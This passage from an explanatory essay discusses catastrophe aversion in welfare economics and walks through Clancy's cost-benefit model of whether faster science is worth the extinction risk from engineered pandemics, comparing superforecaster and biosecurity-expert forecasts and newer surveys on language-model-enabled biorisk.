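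Surveys give little support to the idea that most people are especially averse to many deaths at once. In 13 of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, respondents preferred the more catastrophic risk. In three they preferred to avoid it, and the other three were mixed. The wording of the question also affects the answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked respondents about a disease threatening 600 people, and 72 per cent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the question described the same options in terms of deaths, 78 per cent preferred the gamble.

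Most of these surveys involved fewer than 1,000 possible deaths, with the rest of humanity safe. They are therefore weak evidence about extinction, where the main reason to treat collective death differently is the loss of humanity's future.

Bommier and Zuber (2008) show in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* that aversion to correlated risks also changes how a planner values time. Their planner treats all generations equally and respects people's preferences about independent risks, but may depart from them when risks are collective. Extinction is a collective risk because it would prevent all later generations from existing.

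In a continuous-time version of their formula, a civilisation that enjoys welfare u each year and lasts T years is worth

(1 − e^(−εuT))/ε,

where ε measures the aversion to correlated risk. Each extra year of survival adds less than the one before, and the total can never exceed 1/ε. When the hazard is h, the planner discounts small changes in later welfare at a rate of h + εu. The discount rate can therefore be substantial even if extinction is extremely unlikely and the planner has no pure time preference.

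But this planner behaves very differently from one with an ordinary discount rate when the choice involves a risk of extinction. For a technology that does not change the hazard, the break-even survival probability is

p* = (1/G) × (h + Gεu)/(h + εu).

If h is 0.1 per cent and εu is 1 per cent, the break-even survival probability p* for a gain ratio of 1.25 is 0.98, so the acceptable risk is about 2 per cent. With an ordinary time preference of 1 per cent, the acceptable risk would be 20 per cent. The planner averse to correlated risk accepts less because the existing future is already worth 91 per cent of the maximum value any future could have, so better lives can add little.

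The same ceiling limits the value of a safer future. If the technology also cut the hazard from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent a year, this planner would accept a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. A planner with neither time preference nor aversion to correlated risks would accept a 60 per cent risk.

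## A worked case: faster science and engineered pandemics

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) uses forecasts of pandemics caused by engineered viruses, whereas most of the hazards in the earlier examples were invented. Clancy is an economist at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that considers grants to make scientific research more productive. He asks whether such grants could do more harm than good by bringing new biological weapons sooner. Making science 10 per cent more effective would be worth about $2.5 trillion a year, based on estimates he gave on a podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He put the world's spending on science at about $360 billion a year and the social value of each dollar at about $70.

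### One year of science

Clancy compares the world as it is with a hypothetical one in which all science stops for a year. The comparison measures what a year of research adds, and so what a foundation gains or risks by speeding research up by a year.

The pause's one benefit is that it would delay the start of what Clancy calls the time of perils, sparing everyone one year of exposure. He assumes this period will begin in about fifteen years, when biology will have advanced far enough for small groups to start pandemics deadlier than natural ones. Unlike Thorstad, he uses the term only for the biological danger.

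The pause would reduce future income and health. Clancy estimates that a year without science would permanently lower incomes by 0.25 per cent, and he credits science with about 56 per cent of the rise in life expectancy. These gains arrive slowly, because a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person in the world, whereas a new virus could spread worldwide in weeks.

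He illustrates the balance with a parent who cares equally about a child, born as the dangerous period begins, and a future grandchild. If the danger kills a share d of people each year, an extra year of it costs 2d lifetimes, because a child who dies never has the grandchild. A year of science adds about 0.125 per cent to the grandchild's lifetime welfare through income and 0.26 per cent through health. The two sides balance when

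2d = 0.125% + 0.26%, or d ≈ 0.2%.

This calculation uses logarithmic utility and values a year of healthy life at two years' income, a third of Jones's figure. With Jones's figure, the income gain falls to 0.04 per cent and the break-even death rate to 0.15 per cent. The health gain stays the same because it consists of extra years of life.

Clancy's full model has no pure time preference, but it gives less weight to later years because forecasts become less reliable. He assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide to the effects of science. Of this, 1.6 percentage points is the chance that AI transforms society. If a pause affects neither the date of the change nor welfare afterwards, everything after the change cancels out of the comparison. The 2 per cent then works like an ordinary discount rate, and benefits 74 years away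 count for 22 per cent of their full value.

He uses two models of population. In the simple one, population grows by 0.6 per cent a year for as long as present trends last, and better health speeds that growth, so part of the gain from science is additional people. In the one he prefers, 130 million people are born every year and medical progress gradually slows, so the population levels off at about 13 billion. In this model, science changes how long people live but not how many are born.

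### From forecasts to yearly risks

The risk figures come from a 2022 forecasting tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The participants were specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They spent four months exchanging arguments and had incentives to share their best ones, but neither group materially changed the other's views. Clancy uses the median answers of up to 89 superforecasters and only 14 biosecurity experts.

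| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic kills over 1% of people by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| The same by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| The same by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Clancy's extra deaths a year in the dangerous period | 0.0021% of people | 0.0385% of people |
| Clancy's extra extinction risk a year | 0.00016% (1 in 625,000) | 0.02286% (1 in 4,375) |

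To get the last two rows, Clancy first allows for forecasters who gave a low pandemic risk because they expected AI or some other catastrophe to change the world before 2100. This raises the experts' figure from 10.25 to 14.6 per cent but hardly changes the superforecasters'. He then looks for yearly risks that fit the forecasts for the three dates. The yearly chance of an engineered pandemic rises from 0.04 to 0.08 per cent in 2038 for superforecasters, and from 0.18 to 0.58 per cent in 2037 for experts.

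He assumes that a pandemic that kills between 1 and 10 per cent of people kills 2 per cent on average, and that one that kills more than 10 per cent but leaves survivors kills 20 per cent. He also assumes that no engineered virus could cause extinction before the dangerous period, so he spreads the extinction forecast over the years from then to 2100. The experts' forecast of 1 per cent becomes 1.43 per cent after the allowance for other changes, or 0.023 per cent a year over 63 years.

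Clancy assumes that the danger jumps suddenly and then stays constant, a pattern the forecasters never described. Both groups' answers imply that the danger declines after 2050, and ignoring that decline makes faster science look worse. The groups also differ much more on extinction than on deaths in general. The experts' estimate of the extra death rate is 18 times the superforecasters', while their estimate of extinction risk is 143 times as high.

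### The result without extinction

Clancy expresses the value of science as a multiple of the welfare gained by giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Forecast | Return, simple model | Return, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| No biological danger | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 239 | 48 |
| Death rate at which the return is zero | 0.1545% a year | 0.1315% a year |

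In the preferred model, a year of science with no biological danger is worth about as much as 11 days of the world's present welfare. To cancel that gain, engineered pandemics would have to kill roughly as many people every year as Covid-19 killed in 2021. The experts' forecast is less than a third of that break-even rate, and the superforecasters' is about a sixtieth.

Assuming that the danger starts immediately rather than in fifteen years changes the result little. The assumed 2 per cent chance of a transformed world matters much more, because the danger begins long before the benefits arrive. In an illustrative recalculation of the simple model, raising that chance to 4 per cent lowers the return without biological danger from 331 to about 14, and the break-even death rate from 0.15 to about 0.03 per cent a year. The experts forecast a death rate above this lower threshold, so on their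 figures faster science would fail the test even if extinction were impossible.

The superforecasters' own answers imply a chance of only about 0.05 per cent a year. At that rate the simple model gives science infinite value, because population growth exceeds the discount rate.

### The result with extinction

Extinction would also destroy whatever future lies beyond the present trends, and Clancy's 2 per cent rate does not shrink the value of that future. He measures it in years of present world welfare, meaning today's population living at today's incomes. One extra year of danger puts this future at risk, so faster science breaks even when, to a close approximation,

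extra extinction risk = net gain from a year of science / value of the long-run future.

Clancy takes each group's extinction risk as given and calculates how valuable the future must be for faster science to break even. In the last column, he assumes that better research also reduces the danger by 0.26 per cent, the same proportion by which a year of science reduces ordinary mortality.

| Forecast and model | Break-even value of the future (years) | If research also reduces the danger (years) |
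|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, simple | 90,964 | 106,681 |
| Superforecasters, preferred | 18,967 | 22,246 |
| Biosecurity experts, simple | 472 | 553 |
| Biosecurity experts, preferred | 95 | 111 |

If the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare, faster science fails the break-even test on the experts' figures but passes easily on the superforecasters'. The thresholds should probably be about a third higher, because the danger starts immediately in this part of the model. If it starts in fifteen years instead, there is a 26 per cent chance that the world will have changed before then.

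The value of the long-run future depends heavily on how people discount it. The next table shows an illustrative calculation of the largest acceptable extinction risk, found by rearranging Clancy's formula. The calculation uses his preferred model and the experts' figure for extra deaths, and it assumes that the future population stays at today's level and incomes grow by 1 per cent a year for ever.

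| Discount rate on the long-run future | Value (years) | Largest acceptable risk from one extra year | Experts' 1 in 4,375 | Superforecasters' 1 in 625,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 39 | 1 in 1,800 | acceptable | acceptable |
| 1.5% | 89 | 1 in 4,100 | acceptable | acceptable |
| 0.5% | 400 | 1 in 19,000 | too high | acceptable |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 1 in 280,000 | too high | acceptable |
| 0.02% | 130,000 | 1 in 6 million | too high | too high |

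At discount rates between about 0.1 and 1 per cent, the decision depends on which group is right. Without discounting, very unlikely futures can determine the decision. Clancy points out that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could be worth at least a million years of present welfare, which would make even the superforecasters' estimate of the risk too high to justify faster science. Anyone who distrusts such tiny probabilities has to choose a cutoff below which to ignore them, and pandemic forecasts can't help with that choice.

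### Which forecasters to believe

Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One of his reasons is that the people who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk themselves. Among experts, the best fifth of these predictors put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1 per cent, while the worst fifth put it at 32 per cent. But someone can understand other people's opinions without knowing whether those opinions are right.

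He also suspects the experts of general pessimism. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14 per cent, while the least worried third put it at 0.01 per cent. AI has little bearing on natural disasters, so the gap is decent evidence that temperament affects the answers, although it doesn't show which temperament is better suited to the subject.

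His evidence from past forecasts is weaker. In one earlier exercise, the midpoints of experts' estimates added up to 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, and apparently only one took place. Even if the true expected number had been 2.75, there would have been about a one-in-four chance of seeing one attack or none.

Some of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports on 38 of them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Participants' accuracy was not significantly correlated with their views on long-term risk. These results remove one possible reason for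 preferring the superforecasters but give no reason to prefer the experts.

The superforecasters did worse on AI. They gave AI systems a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This matters to Clancy's model because AI could both make biological weapons easier to develop and end present trends before the benefits of research arrive.

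### Newer forecasts of pandemic risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about large language models. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

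These figures cannot go straight into Clancy's model, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one person in 80,000, while the tournament's questions covered pandemics that kill at least one in 100. For a rise of 1.2 percentage points to cancel the gains from science through deaths alone, the average epidemic would have to kill about 11 per cent of humanity. The survey therefore supports the idea that the danger could rise sharply, but it provides little evidence about extinction, on which Clancy's result depends.

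A later trial gives the superforecasters some support. In mid-2025, the organisation Active Site tested whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts. After seeing it, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skills, the chance of an outbreak would double. One trial of the models available in 2025 is weak evidence about later models, but it shows that new evidence can narrow a disagreement that persisted through four months of argument.

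### Delaying the danger or the defences

A pause in science helps only if the danger depends on discoveries not yet made. Clancy gives even odds that the necessary knowledge already exists and that progress in AI will eventually make it usable. The 2025 survey fits this possibility. The experts raised their estimates because of what language models might do, without any new discovery in biology. If it is already too late, a pause leaves the danger unchanged and loses the benefits. In the simple model, science then has a return of 305 even on the experts' forecast.

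Research may also help to end the danger. About one in twenty new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned Covid-19, and Clancy expects scientists to respond just as quickly to engineered pandemics. If faster science brings both weapons and defences a year sooner, the dangerous period starts a year earlier but may also end a year earlier. Under his assumptions, the earlier end only partly offsets the earlier start, because the world may have changed before the defences would have arrived. For a 50-year dangerous period that starts in 15 years, ending a year earlier cancels about 36 per cent of the exposure added by starting a year earlier.

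Better research could also make every dangerous year less deadly. The dangerous period lasts 50 years on average in Clancy's model, so an extra year adds about 2 per cent to total exposure. Research would therefore have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 per cent to offset the extra year, but Clancy estimates a cut of only 0.26 per cent.

He also argues for a lasting acceleration on the grounds that governments and large companies can afford new technologies before small groups can, so faster progress widens their lead. If small groups are always twenty years behind, for example, raising the growth of knowledge from 2 to 3 per cent a year increases large organisations' capabilities from about 1.5 to 1.8 times those of small groups. The argument assumes that only small groups attack and that large organisations use their lead for defence. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh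 suggests that modern economies may be systematically better at producing dangerous capabilities than at building safeguards. If Leigh is right, a technological lead alone will not provide enough protection.

Clancy estimates a roughly 6 per cent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He multiplies a 25 per cent chance that the experts are right by a 50 per cent chance that it is not too late and a 50 per cent chance that faster science cannot reduce the danger. He acknowledges that this does not settle the question, because the loss in those cases could outweigh the gains in all the others.

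If, for illustration, the experts' estimate of the added risk has a 6 per cent chance of being right, that is equivalent to an added risk of about 1 in 70,000. With the gains from the preferred model, this is enough to reject faster science if the long-run future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. The calculation leaves out the cases in which faster science prevents extinction, and those might cancel the loss entirely. So whether research reduces the danger from engineered viruses faster than it creates it may matter more to the decision than how large that danger is.

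Clancy is reluctant to rely on models that depart so far from historical experience. He recommends treating faster science and lower biological risk as separate goals, each with its own policies, while taking extra care in unusually dangerous fields. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could separate useful from harmful technology for long, and guessed that secrecy might hold for about five years. Clancy replies that if AI may soon transform the world, even a few years' head start for defences could be valuable.
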